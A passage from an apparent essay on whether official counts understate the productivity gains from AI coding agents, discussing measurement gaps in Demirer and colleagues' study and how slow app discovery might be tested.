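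Much software also never appears in a public project or an app store. Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that it had identified only 24% of the people using autonomous agents. They leave out internal business software, and their release figures include only people who had issued a release in the weeks before adopting a tool, so someone who published a first program thanks to AI would not count. White's file converter, which did what she wanted and had one user, would not count either. The app-store figures cover only new apps, so they miss improvements to existing ones.

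This reply explains why the gains could be larger than the counts suggest, but it isn't evidence that they are. Private software has reviewers and testers too, and He and colleagues found them overloaded. The idea that users are slow to arrive is easier to test. Demirer and colleagues say their app-store results hold for periods other than three months, though agents were barely a year old when the data ended. If apps released in 2025 still have almost no users in 2027, slow discovery will be a much less convincing explanation.
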